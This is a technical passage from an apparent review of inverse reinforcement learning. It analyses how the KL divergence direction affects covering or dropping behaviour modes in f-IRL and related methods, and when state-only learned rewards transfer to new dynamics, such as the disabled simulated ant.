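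In their simplest experiment, Ke and colleagues gave the learner a single choice among three actions, a, b and c. The expert picks a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner must always pick a, always pick b, or use a fixed mixture that picks a and b equally often but sometimes picks c. Forward KL favours the mixture, because always picking a or always picking b gives an infinite divergence. Reverse KL favours a single action unless the mixture almost never picks c. Jensen-Shannon is in between, and its formula favours the mixture exactly when the mixture picks c less than half the time.

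The second experiment used a three-by-three grid with an undesirable state in the centre and an expert who demonstrated more than one path. Of the policies the learner could use, the one with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the expert's paths. The best policies under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon interpolated between paths, which Ke and colleagues consider unsafe. Gradient-based training gave the same pattern.

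These experiments show that covering several modes is dangerous when the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour, but not that it is unsafe in general. A learner that could toss a coin and then commit to left or right would cover both options without hitting anything, and both divergences would be zero.

Ke and colleagues did not test this issue in their larger experiments, because each expert was a trained policy with a single mode. They compared reverse KL with Jensen-Shannon on six simulated robots. Reverse KL scored higher on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two scored similarly on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. These scores do not measure imitation alone, because the researchers mixed in the true reward with a weight of 20% after both methods had been slow to learn from demonstrations alone.

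Reverse KL can cover several modes. Ghasemipour and colleagues used it in all their experiments with hand-written state distributions. A simulated point learned to match complex targets with several peaks, and an arm with seven joints learned to trace a sine wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. A robot arm that had to spread its gripper's time evenly over part of a table learned various ways of pushing a block around the region without losing it over the edge. Although each action came from a simple distribution, a series of actions can send different runs to different places. These experiments did not test forward KL, so they do not show which direction works better for such targets.

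The same paper compared the two directions on ordinary demonstrations, using AIRL for reverse KL and a new method, FAIRL, for forward KL. Neither was consistently better. On Ant with four demonstrations, FAIRL scored 6,607 and AIRL 6,024, while on HalfCheetah FAIRL scored 7,924 and AIRL 8,043. Ghasemipour and colleagues had expected mode-seeking to help when demonstrations are scarce, but concluded that their results neither supported nor refuted this. They noted that, with enough tuning, either method could beat the other.

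This comparison may also fail to isolate the direction of the KL. FAIRL trains the policy on −u log u, whose average over the learner's data is minus the forward KL. But the program holds u fixed while the policy changes, which drops a term from the gradient. The correct signal, −h_f, is u. For the coin-tossing learner in the two-route example, a state-only version of the FAIRL signal would be −0.61 at A and +0.35 at B and C. It would push the learner towards the second route, although the expert prefers the first. FAIRL's good scores may therefore not come from minimising forward KL. This also weakens the earlier comparison with behaviour cloning, which assumed that the two methods minimise the same divergence.

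In f-IRL, the choice of divergence affects the policy less directly than in any of these methods, because it affects only the reward. SAC then fits a Gaussian to a target distribution over actions using reverse KL, whichever divergence trains the reward. With forward KL, f-IRL may therefore learn a reward that favours passing an obstacle on either side, while SAC learns a policy that passes it on only one.

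*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared forward and reverse KL in this inner step. Reverse KL had stronger guarantees that each update would improve the policy. In simple environments with continuous actions, forward KL led to more exploration but could end with a worse policy. The two did not differ significantly with discrete actions or on standard benchmarks. Chan and colleagues suggest the benchmark result arises because the best actions there mostly form a single peak.

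Dropping a mode can also be the failure that matters. An agent that should explore a whole room fails if it explores only half of it, and a robot that should divide its time between two work stations fails if it ignores one. Forward KL is the more natural choice in such cases, but f-IRL evaluates its gradient only on sampled trajectories. If the learner never visits the second station, the forward KL gradient won't reflect the omission unless the covariance also includes expert trajectories.

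Image generation has the same problem, since one text prompt can have many good pictures. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces reward maximisation with a forward KL objective that matches the relative probabilities of a group of generated images to their rewards. In a small test with several high-reward clusters, ordinary reward maximisation collapsed onto one cluster, while TMPO covered them all. On a large image model, TMPO increased diversity by an average of 9.1% over the best existing methods. Its guarantee covers only the images in each sampled group, so, like f-IRL, it cannot protect a mode that the model has stopped producing.

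### KL direction and regularisation strength

Recent work on language models disputes whether the direction of the KL determines how many modes a trained model covers. These models are usually trained to maximise a reward minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected the choice of divergence as a remedy for lost diversity, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss to reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) qualify the usual view that forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking, arguing in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model and β also determine the target distribution. When β is small, that distribution often has most of its probability on a few outputs, under either direction.

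The strength of a KL penalty determines whether the model concentrates on the best option, while its direction affects how quickly this happens as the reward gap grows relative to β. Suppose the reference model gives each of two options a probability of one half, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. A reverse KL penalty leaves the worse option with a probability of 0.005%. With a forward KL penalty, the formula in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives 4.8%. That paper proves that forward KL also puts nearly all the probability on the best option once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested entropy, forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties at a range of strengths. It found that they all either reduced correctness or distorted the mix of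 correct answers more than its own method did.

This dispute applies only partly to f-IRL, where the target ρ_E is fixed in advance and the temperature does not change it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a closer parallel, in which the model cannot represent its target. The reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 otherwise, and the target keeps the reference model's mix of valid outputs while dropping the invalid ones. One candidate keeps almost the right mix but is valid only 93% of the time. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives a single output a probability of 88%. Training with a reverse KL penalty favours the second candidate once β falls below about 0.064. As with state B in the two-route example, reverse KL favours avoiding what the target excludes over keeping the right proportions elsewhere.

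Strength matters more directly when someone reuses a learned reward. Suppose a new agent trains with α = 0.1 on the rewards in the earlier table, which were learned with α = 1. The forward KL reward still gives even odds, but the Jensen-Shannon reward favours the first route by 16 to 1 and the reverse KL reward by about 11,700 to 1. A lower temperature can therefore turn a modest difference between the divergences into an almost complete loss of one route.

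### Evidence from f-IRL's experiments

The Reacher experiments are the most relevant test in *f-IRL*, because the arm cannot reach more than half of either target. *f-IRL* singles out the forward KL version for its results on forward KL, as theory suggests. On reverse KL, however, it singles out the Jensen-Shannon version, even though a method that minimises reverse KL exactly should do at least as well on that measure as any other. One possible explanation is that the reverse KL version is more sensitive to errors in the density ratio in states that the target nearly excludes, where h_f for Jensen-Shannon hardly changes.

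The two-goal version of the task could have shown whether any method dropped a mode, since the peaks are about six standard deviations apart, but the paper reports only the two divergences and not how much time the fingertip spent near each goal. The reverse KL curves cannot show whether a method dropped a mode, because a learner that perfectly matched one of two equal peaks and ignored the other would have a reverse KL of just 0.69, and the plotted values stayed above 2 for other reasons.

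*f-IRL* plots the rewards learned with forward and reverse KL in the square-room test whose target is a single bell curve at the centre, and describes them as showing the expected mode-covering and mode-seeking behaviour. But this target has no second peak for a learner to cover or drop, so the two rewards could at most favour a wider or narrower region around the same peak.

Every method also matched this target closely, so the learners must behave almost identically, and any large difference between their rewards should have little effect on what the agent does. Such a difference could come from the networks' starting values, the path training took, or places the agent rarely visits. The plots don't show whether the cause is one of these or the divergence.

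On the locomotion benchmarks, the three versions differ substantially only on Ant. The table gives the average return and standard deviation, both as shares of the expert's return.

| Version of f-IRL | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.05 |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 ± 0.38 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.77 ± 0.18 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.22 |

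Forward KL has the highest average in every column and its spread is never large, which is mild evidence that it trains more reliably on this robot. But each entry comes from only three training runs. Two runs at 0.85 and one failure at 0.20 would produce almost exactly the reverse KL result for one demonstration. The Jensen-Shannon score drops when the demonstrations increase from 4 to 16, which also looks like the effect of a bad run, since more data should not make imitation harder. Averaged over all four robots and all three amounts of data, forward KL scores 0.90, Jensen-Shannon 0.89 and reverse KL 0.88.

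Even a reliable difference between the three versions on Ant would be hard to attribute to mode-covering. The locomotion experiments mix expert trajectories into the covariance, so none of the versions follows the exact gradient of its divergence. The demonstrations also come from one trained policy running forward, and the score is the return under the true reward, so an agent that copied only part of the expert's behaviour could still score well if that part moved it forward quickly.

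## Conditions under which a state-only reward transfers to new dynamics

A learned reward can reproduce an expert's behaviour perfectly under one set of dynamics but fail under another. The best-understood cause is potential shaping, which changes the reward but not the optimal policy.

### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential. Shaping replaces the true reward r with

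r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains the potential of each state on entering it and loses it again on leaving, so almost all the added terms cancel along a trajectory. In a task without a time limit, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. As Fu and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping has this property for every Φ, and that no other added term has it under all possible dynamics.

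A reward that depends on the action but not on the next state can fail to transfer to new dynamics. Such a reward can contain a shaping term only by using the action in place of the state it leads to, and this replacement is correct only under the original dynamics.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. With a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S, shaping moves the reward from the states to the actions, so that a earns +1, b earns −1 and everything else earns 0. Under either reward, the agent always chooses a. If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent that trains on the shaped reward still chooses a, so it keeps visiting B.

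### Disentangled rewards and decomposability

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Their remedy for shaping is to let the learned reward depend only on the state. This works if the dynamics meet their decomposability condition. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

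Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a true reward r(s) and a learned reward r′(s) that produce the same soft-optimal policy under decomposable dynamics. It concludes that r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The proof has three steps:

1. A soft-optimal policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If two rewards give the same policy, their Q-values can differ only by an amount that is the same for every action, so Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for some function Φ.
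2. Substituting this into the equation that defines Q gives r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s). The two rewards therefore differ by a shaping term.
3. Neither reward depends on the action, so E[Φ(s′) | s, a] cannot depend on it either. Under deterministic dynamics, all the states that can follow s must then have the same potential. Each link makes two potentials equal, and since all states are linked, Φ is constant.

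The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a constant, which does not affect behaviour if the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts.

The third step fails when the dynamics are random, because two actions can have the same average potential without every possible next state having the same potential. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a counterexample with two states, 0 and 1, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The two states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable. But the actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random, and the true reward multiplied by −1 explains this behaviour equally well. That reward also depends only on the state, but it would lead an agent to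 state 0 instead of state 1 under new dynamics where its actions affected the next state.

Random dynamics require a stronger condition. If, in every state, a function's average value at the next state is the same for all actions, then the function must be constant. Under this condition, step 3 holds as before.

Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. For rewards of the form r′(s, a), this holds because some dynamics make every action in s lead to the same next state. Under those dynamics, a true reward that depends only on the state leaves the agent indifferent between actions, so r′ must not favour any of them. Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state, but that version is too strong because shaping that refers explicitly to s′ preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics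 without being state-only.

### What f-IRL needs beyond the theorem

*f-IRL* borrows both theorems and concludes that its learned reward is robust to all dynamics. It calls decomposability a mild condition that its test environments can satisfy, but gives no proof. Decomposability is defined in terms of reaching each state with positive probability, which is not meaningful for a single point in a continuous space. The definition therefore does not apply directly to simulated robots.

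Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the learned reward already produces the expert's policy, but f-IRL matches only the state marginal, which different policies can share. Burnwal and colleagues note that a state-action distribution uniquely determines the policy, because dividing the probability of each state-action pair by the probability of its state gives the probability of the action in that state. A state marginal doesn't include the pair probabilities needed for this calculation.

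Suppose an agent chooses between states A and B at each of two steps. One expert always switches, producing A-B and B-A equally often, while another never switches, producing A-A and B-B equally often. Both spend half their time in each state, so f-IRL would learn a reward of zero from either. Its agent would choose at random, matching the state marginal perfectly but behaving like neither expert.

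The problem disappears if the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward. The exponential formula already implied this for deterministic dynamics, and the following argument extends it to stochastic dynamics. Suppose two policies have the same state marginal, and each is soft-optimal for its own state-only reward. Under either reward, they have the same expected return. If the policies were different, the first would need higher entropy than the second, because it uniquely maximizes expected return plus entropy under the first reward. By the same reasoning, the second would need higher entropy than the first. Both cannot be true, so the policies are the same.

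The guarantee therefore rests on four assumptions in addition to decomposability.

**The true reward depends only on the state.** The usual rewards for simulated walking robots penalise large torques, so they violate this assumption to some extent. In the two-route example, suppose all three states have zero reward, but the action that starts the second route carries a penalty of log 3. The expert takes the first route three times in four, and f-IRL learns its usual reward of 0.366 at A and −0.183 at B and C. If the dynamics then change so that the penalised action leads to A twice and the other action leads to C twice, an agent using the true reward would choose C over A by 3 to 1, while an agent using the learned reward would choose A over C by 3 to 1.

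**The expert is soft-optimal at the assumed temperature.** A wrong temperature alone does little harm. If the expert's temperature is 0.5 and the algorithm assumes 1, the learned reward is twice the true one, and a new agent trained at temperature 1 behaves as the expert would. An expert that always takes the best action is a bigger problem, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much.

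**The target is attainable.** This follows from the first two assumptions if the data give the expert's exact state marginal under the learner's own dynamics. If the target is a hand-written density, there may be no true reward to recover, so the theorem does not guarantee transfer.

**The match is exact.** In practice it never is, because demonstrations are finite and training stops early.

AIRL needs similar assumptions. Fu and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, AIRL's separate shaping term recovers the value function at the optimum, and its state-only reward recovers the true reward up to a constant. f-IRL doesn't need a shaping term because it trains each policy on the state-only reward by reinforcement learning.

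### A transfer failure in the two-route example

Decomposability can fail even when the four other assumptions hold. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 0, −2 and 2, with α = 1. Both routes have a return of zero, so the expert takes each half the time. A reward of zero everywhere produces the same behaviour. If f-IRL starts from this zero reward, every divergence is zero from the first iteration and the reward never changes.

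Suppose new dynamics offer a choice between visiting A twice and visiting C twice. The returns under the true reward are 0 and 4, so a soft-optimal agent chooses C with probability e⁴/(1 + e⁴) = 0.98. Under the learned reward, it chooses C with probability 0.50.

The dynamics are not decomposable. The starting state links A and B because it offers a choice between them, but C is not linked to any other state because it can be reached only from B, which leads nowhere else. The sum of the rewards at B and C can therefore be inferred from the expert's behaviour, but the individual rewards cannot.

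The learned reward differs from the true one by +2 at B and −2 at C. This difference is a shaping term with a potential of 2 at C and 0 elsewhere (γ = 1, since the example has no discounting). Shaping normally depends on the next state, so restricting the reward to states might be expected to exclude it. Here it does not, because the state after B is always C, and a reward for being in B also works as a reward for moving to C.

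Letting an agent in B either stay there or move on to C links the two states and fixes the example. The possible trajectories are then A-A, B-C and B-B, with true returns of 0, 0 and −4. Only constant functions have the same sum along all three, so an exact match determines the reward up to a constant. Starting from zero, f-IRL would recover the exact rewards of 0, −2 and 2 for A, B and C, because its updates always add up to zero across the states.

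However, the expert would take B-B in only 0.9% of runs, and those runs are the only evidence of how B and C differ. A set of 100 demonstrations has a 40% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, no finite reward would match the sample, and the estimated gap between B and C would keep growing during training.

### Do typical dynamics meet the condition?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that transfer should rarely fail for this reason. They consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to check, and replace it with a condition on the matrix P of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They conclude that AIRL's state-only reward is correct up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states.

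Zhang and colleagues then show that random transition matrices almost always meet this condition. When each row of P is a random probability distribution over all states, one singular value of P − I is zero and the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. Adding a few obstacles, which set some transition probabilities to zero, changes the singular values little, although wider barriers push some of them further from 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm instead. They recommend PPO, which learns only from fresh data, for recovering the reward, and SAC for training the new agent.

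The rank condition is not sufficient. In the two-state example where actions have no effect, P − I has rank 1, as required, but the reward with the wrong sign still fits perfectly. The proof goes wrong when it averages the equation from step 2 over the expert's actions. Averaging removes the requirement that every action give the same result, and that requirement forced the potential to be constant. P − I has rank |S| − 1 whenever the expert's movements eventually settle into a single group of states, so we can infer little from the rank about what the expert's choices reveal.

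Random matrices satisfy the correct condition if each action has its own independent matrix, but only weakly. With 2,500 states and two actions, the difference between the two matrices has a largest singular value of about 0.06. A wrong potential would therefore change the comparison between the actions by at most about 6% of the potential's size, so detecting it would take a lot of data. Robots differ from this random case because each state leads to only a few nearby ones.

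### When the fit is only approximate

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask how well a reward transfers when it only approximately explains the expert's behavior. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the policy it produces scores within ε of the best possible for every dynamics in the set, where the score is the true reward plus the entropy bonus. In the failed two-route example, the best score is 4.02 and the policy from the learned reward scores 2.69, so ε is 1.33.

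In their two-state example, a reward with a large error can still fit the experts almost exactly. One expert acts under the dynamics described above, where actions have no effect. A second expert has the same true reward but acts under dynamics where the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, or 0.25 + β if the agent takes the first action in state 0, where β is small. For any β above zero, perfect knowledge of both experts determines the reward up to a constant. But the reward with the wrong sign fits the first expert exactly and the second almost exactly.

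Under the new dynamics, the agent can never leave state 1. In state 0, the first action keeps it there and the second moves it to state 1. At each step, the agent leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 under the true reward and 0.04 under the wrong one. These dynamics reproduce the published loss of about 4.81. The paper's formula for them appears to contain a misprint, because taken literally it gives a loss of about 1.1.

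Both rewards in this example depend only on the state, so f-IRL could have the same problem. In theory, the second expert alone would determine a state-only reward, because its first action has a slight effect. But with β = 0.01, it chooses that action 49.8% of the time, while an agent with the wrong reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. Telling them apart with 97.5% confidence would take roughly 190,000 observed choices in state 0.

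The guarantees that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove depend on how much two sets of dynamics differ. The possible shaping terms under one set of dynamics form a subspace, like a plane through the origin in the space of all rewards. An expert's behaviour identifies the true reward only up to a term in that subspace. A second expert under different dynamics has a different subspace, so together the two experts leave only the overlap ambiguous. If the two subspaces are nearly parallel, a small error in fit still allows a large error in the reward. Principal angles measure how close to parallel they are, extending the ordinary angle between two planes to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is always zero, because a constant is a shaping term under any dynamics.

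For two experts, the second principal angle θ₂ is the important one. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then that reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = K ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2),

where K depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large. In the two-route example, the second expert could act under the new dynamics, choosing between A twice and C twice. Its behaviour would determine the difference between the rewards at A and C, and the first expert's behaviour would then determine the reward at B.

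With one expert, transfer is guaranteed only to similar dynamics. The bound is

ε = max( K₁ ε̂, K₂ D² sin² θ_max ),

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. Even a perfect fit leaves the second term.

These theorems cover rewards that can depend on both state and action. They also hold for state-only rewards, but they do not use that restriction, so they may be far too pessimistic in that case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention state-only rewards as another way to remove the ambiguity, and leave smaller classes of rewards to future work.

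The constants are also very large. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, two of the factors in K multiply to about 2 trillion. One of them grows exponentially with the reward divided by the temperature, so the bound is looser for experts that act more predictably. The guarantee is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for calculating how much data to collect.

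An experiment in a grid world supports the role of the angle. Two experts faced equally strong wind, one from the north and the other from the east. When the wind was stronger, their dynamics differed more, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with south wind and to one with rearranged actions.

### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin and colleagues propose a method in which the learner chooses, before each round of demonstrations, which of the available dynamics the expert should act under.

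They measure information about the reward by the curvature of the optimal value, which is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the reward's parameters. For a tabular reward, this is the sensitivity of expected visits used in the f-IRL gradient, with an entry H(x, s) for each pair of states. If the curvature in some direction is high, a small change to the reward in that direction noticeably changes the expert's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that part of the reward. If the curvature is zero, that part can't be identified from any amount of data from those dynamics, as with how the second route's return divides between B and C.

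With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, the curvature is the covariance of visit counts divided by α, so the f-IRL gradient becomes

∂L_f / ∂r(x) = (1/T) Σ_s H(x, s) h_f(u(s)).

The same matrix therefore determines both what the expert's behaviour can reveal about the reward and how f-IRL changes it.

For random dynamics, Villin and colleagues calculate the curvature from advantages, which measure how each action changes expected future visits compared with the policy's average action. An f-IRL implementation could correct its gradient the same way, but it would have to estimate the advantages.

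Curvature also depends on how predictable the expert is. For a choice between two routes, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first. An expert that chooses C over A 98% of the time therefore gives about one thirteenth as much information about the difference in return as one that chooses each equally often.

The method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the dynamics that would add the most information relative to what the learner already has. After n rounds, the largest loss under any of the available dynamics shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The error in the reward itself shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the loss shrinks faster because it depends on the square of that error near the correct reward.

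Under dynamics outside the available set, an additional loss can arise that more data does not reduce. It comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour under the new dynamics but not under any of the available ones. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the temperature is known. It applies directly to tabular state-only rewards, which are a special case of linear rewards, but does not cover neural-network rewards.

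In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with the same goals but different walls. Active selection reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The version that achieved it skipped the initial cycling phase that the 1/n guarantee requires. The version with that phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which reveals that all the states it can reach have the same reward.

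A second experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions, and sets of ten dynamics to choose from. Rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of dynamics in the "uniformly diverse" sets, while some pairs were much more alike than others in the "arbitrarily diverse" sets. The table gives 100 times the largest loss across 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
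|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection, with initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning under one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several dynamics mattered much more than the order in which they were selected when the sets were uniformly diverse, but active selection had a clear advantage in the other sets. A reward learned under only one dynamics transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert's actions. The rewards in these experiments could depend on actions, so a state-only reward might have done better.

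## Transfer experiments with the disabled ant and other tasks

Fu and colleagues designed the main test of reward transfer in this literature to evaluate AIRL. An expert learns to run forward as a simulated ant with four working legs, and a learner infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. A new policy then learns from that reward to control an ant whose two front legs are shrunken and disabled. The policy's score is its return under the true reward, which the learner has no access to.

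Copying the old policy to the disabled ant fails because the policy's torques suit four working legs. Two of those legs contribute little in the new body, and the ant soon reaches positions that did not occur in training. A GAIL policy that was close to optimal in the healthy ant did not move the disabled ant forward at all. The healthy ant runs sideways, while a disabled ant trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs.

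Fu and colleagues also ran a smaller test of how the form of the reward affects transfer, using random environments with 16 states, four actions and a true reward that depends only on the state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new random dynamics. With a state-action reward, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward, and the new policy did only slightly better than random choice. In a maze whose walls moved between training and testing, state-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal.

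On the ant, though, restricting the reward to states did not by itself make it transfer well. GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, scored −44.8 with a state-action reward and −43.4 with a state-only one. It had trouble learning a good reward on the healthy ant, so there was little to transfer.

### The f-IRL results

*f-IRL* repeated the ant test with its own method and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Its main table gives these returns in the disabled ant:

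| What the disabled ant uses | Return | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from GAIL | −29.9 | AIRL paper |
| Reward from AIRL | 130.3 | AIRL paper |
| Reward from maximum-entropy method | 145.5 | New experiment |
| Reward from f-IRL | 141.1 | New experiment |
| True reward | 315.5 | Same as in AIRL paper |

The GAIL figure is a copying error. In the AIRL paper, GAIL scores −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 with the disabled ant. The conclusion still holds, since both scores show that the old policy failed.

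The f-IRL reward produced about 45% as much return as the true reward. This is reasonable evidence that a state-only reward learned from a healthy ant can teach a damaged one to move forward. But the maximum-entropy reward did slightly better, so the result gives no reason to prefer f-IRL to its closest rival. The comparison with AIRL is weaker still, because *f-IRL* could not reproduce AIRL's published performance, and the number of demonstrations used in the original experiment was unknown.

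*f-IRL* reports in an appendix a much higher score of 232.5, or 74% of the return from the true reward, and claims that the method beats the baselines by a large margin when it has more expert trajectories. The score is from the best run with up to 50 trajectories, while the baseline scores are unchanged. Picking the best run raises a score even if the extra data doesn't help. For example, three runs that average 141.1 could include one at 232.5 if the other two averaged about 95.

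Several details of the main result are also unclear. One appendix says that f-IRL learned from 16 expert trajectories and another says 32. The paper does not say which divergence f-IRL used in this test, how many runs there were, or how much their results varied. The instructions that Ni and colleagues published with their code let users choose any reward model saved during training to use in the transfer step. If the choice followed no fixed rule, it could account for some of the difference between methods.

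The gap between 141.1 and 315.5 could have several causes, including errors in the learned reward and a penalty on large torques, which a state-only reward cannot express. In the standard simulated ant, this penalty is half the sum of the squared control signals. *f-IRL* describes its ant as a slightly modified version of the standard one but does not give the reward formula. Some penalty seems to remain, because an ant rewarded only for forward progress would have to move backwards to score −43 or −59.

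A missing torque penalty probably explains only a small part of the gap. On the ordinary ant, letting ML-IRL's reward depend on actions raised its score by only 5% of the expert's return. The penalty may matter more for a damaged ant, but its effect would have to be far larger to explain a loss of over half the return.

### Reusing the reward or relearning it from old data

Zeng and colleagues ran the same test with a single expert trajectory and added a second way to use it. In reward transfer, the algorithm learns a reward in the healthy ant, and a new policy is trained on that reward in the disabled ant. In data transfer, the algorithm learns a new reward directly in the disabled ant from the healthy ant's demonstration.

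| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

With one trajectory, f-IRL scored slightly higher here than it did with 16 or 32 in its own paper. Having too few demonstrations is therefore unlikely to explain the original score of 141.1, so extra data is also a less convincing explanation for the score of 232.5. This experiment is the closest to an independent replication of the f-IRL transfer result, and it supports the basic finding that the reward partly transfers.

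ML-IRL outscored f-IRL by about 31 points in reward transfer and 33 in data transfer. The two had scored almost the same when the dynamics were unchanged. The transfer table gives no spreads, so it is hard to tell whether this advantage is real. IQ-Learn failed in both settings, which is unsurprising for reward transfer because its reward depends on the original dynamics.

Both f-IRL and ML-IRL did better when they relearned the reward from old data. If the original reward were exact, relearning should often do worse. Suppose the true reward in the two-route example is 0.549 at A and zero elsewhere. The expert then spends 3/4 of its time in A and 1/8 each in B and C. Now suppose the dynamics change so that the second route visits C twice and skips B.

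In reward transfer, the f-IRL reward of 0.366 at A and −0.183 at C gives a new agent odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the first route, the same as the true reward. In data transfer, the learner tries to match the old shares of time. The old data has six times as much time in A as in C, so descent under any of the three divergences ends with odds of 6 to 1. The learner copies a side effect of the old dynamics, which split the second route's time between B and C.

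The ant results show the opposite, which suggests that the learned reward was far from exact in the states that mattered for the disabled ant. A reward network trained in the healthy ant gets data on running, and on the falls and stumbles of learners with four working legs, but probably very little on crawling with two, so it has to extrapolate in the disabled ant. Data transfer avoids this problem because the network trains on the states that the disabled ant visits. The improvement was almost the same for both methods, at 32 points for f-IRL and 34 for ML-IRL, so the cause is probably something they share.

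Another possible cause is the training process, since data transfer trains the policy and reward together, whereas reward transfer trains a new policy on a finished reward. However, under unchanged dynamics, new agents trained on finished rewards did about as well as the originals, which counts against this explanation. Training a new policy in the disabled ant on the reward learned there would test this directly. A score near 189 would suggest that extrapolation is the cause, and a score near 156 would suggest the training process.

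Data transfer is also difficult because an ant with two shrunken legs cannot match the healthy ant's states. A classifier can probably distinguish the two bodies by their legs alone, in which case the estimated density ratio would be close to zero at nearly all the learner's states. If Zeng and colleagues kept the expert trajectories in the covariance, as the published version of f-IRL does, the update would then be close to a maximum-entropy one. That may be another reason f-IRL and ML-IRL gained by such similar amounts.

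The choice also depends on what is available, since reward transfer needs only the saved reward, while data transfer needs the demonstrations. Both require training in the new environment, but data transfer repeats the whole learning process for every new body.

### How the policy optimiser affects AIRL

The two AIRL entries in the table probably come from different programs. The 130.3 matches the figure in the original AIRL paper, where Fu and colleagues trained policies with TRPO, an optimiser that limits the size of each policy update. Zeng and colleagues ran their other comparisons on SAC, so the −5.39 is probably a SAC result. If so, comparing the two entries would mix the effect of the optimiser with the effect of relearning the reward.

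In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the optimiser can matter a great deal. SAC helped AIRL imitate the expert but spoiled the reward it recovered. Like Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, they recommend PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO, for learning the reward and SAC for training the new policy.

Their theoretical explanation concerns the entropy bonus. They assume that the expert maximises ordinary return while the learner uses SAC, which also pays for entropy. If AIRL reproduces the expert's policy under these assumptions, the recovered reward is

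r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)].

The first three terms are the true reward plus shaping, as in the earlier proof for state-only rewards. The last term depends on the expert's policy, which depends on the original dynamics, so it may give the wrong guidance under new dynamics.

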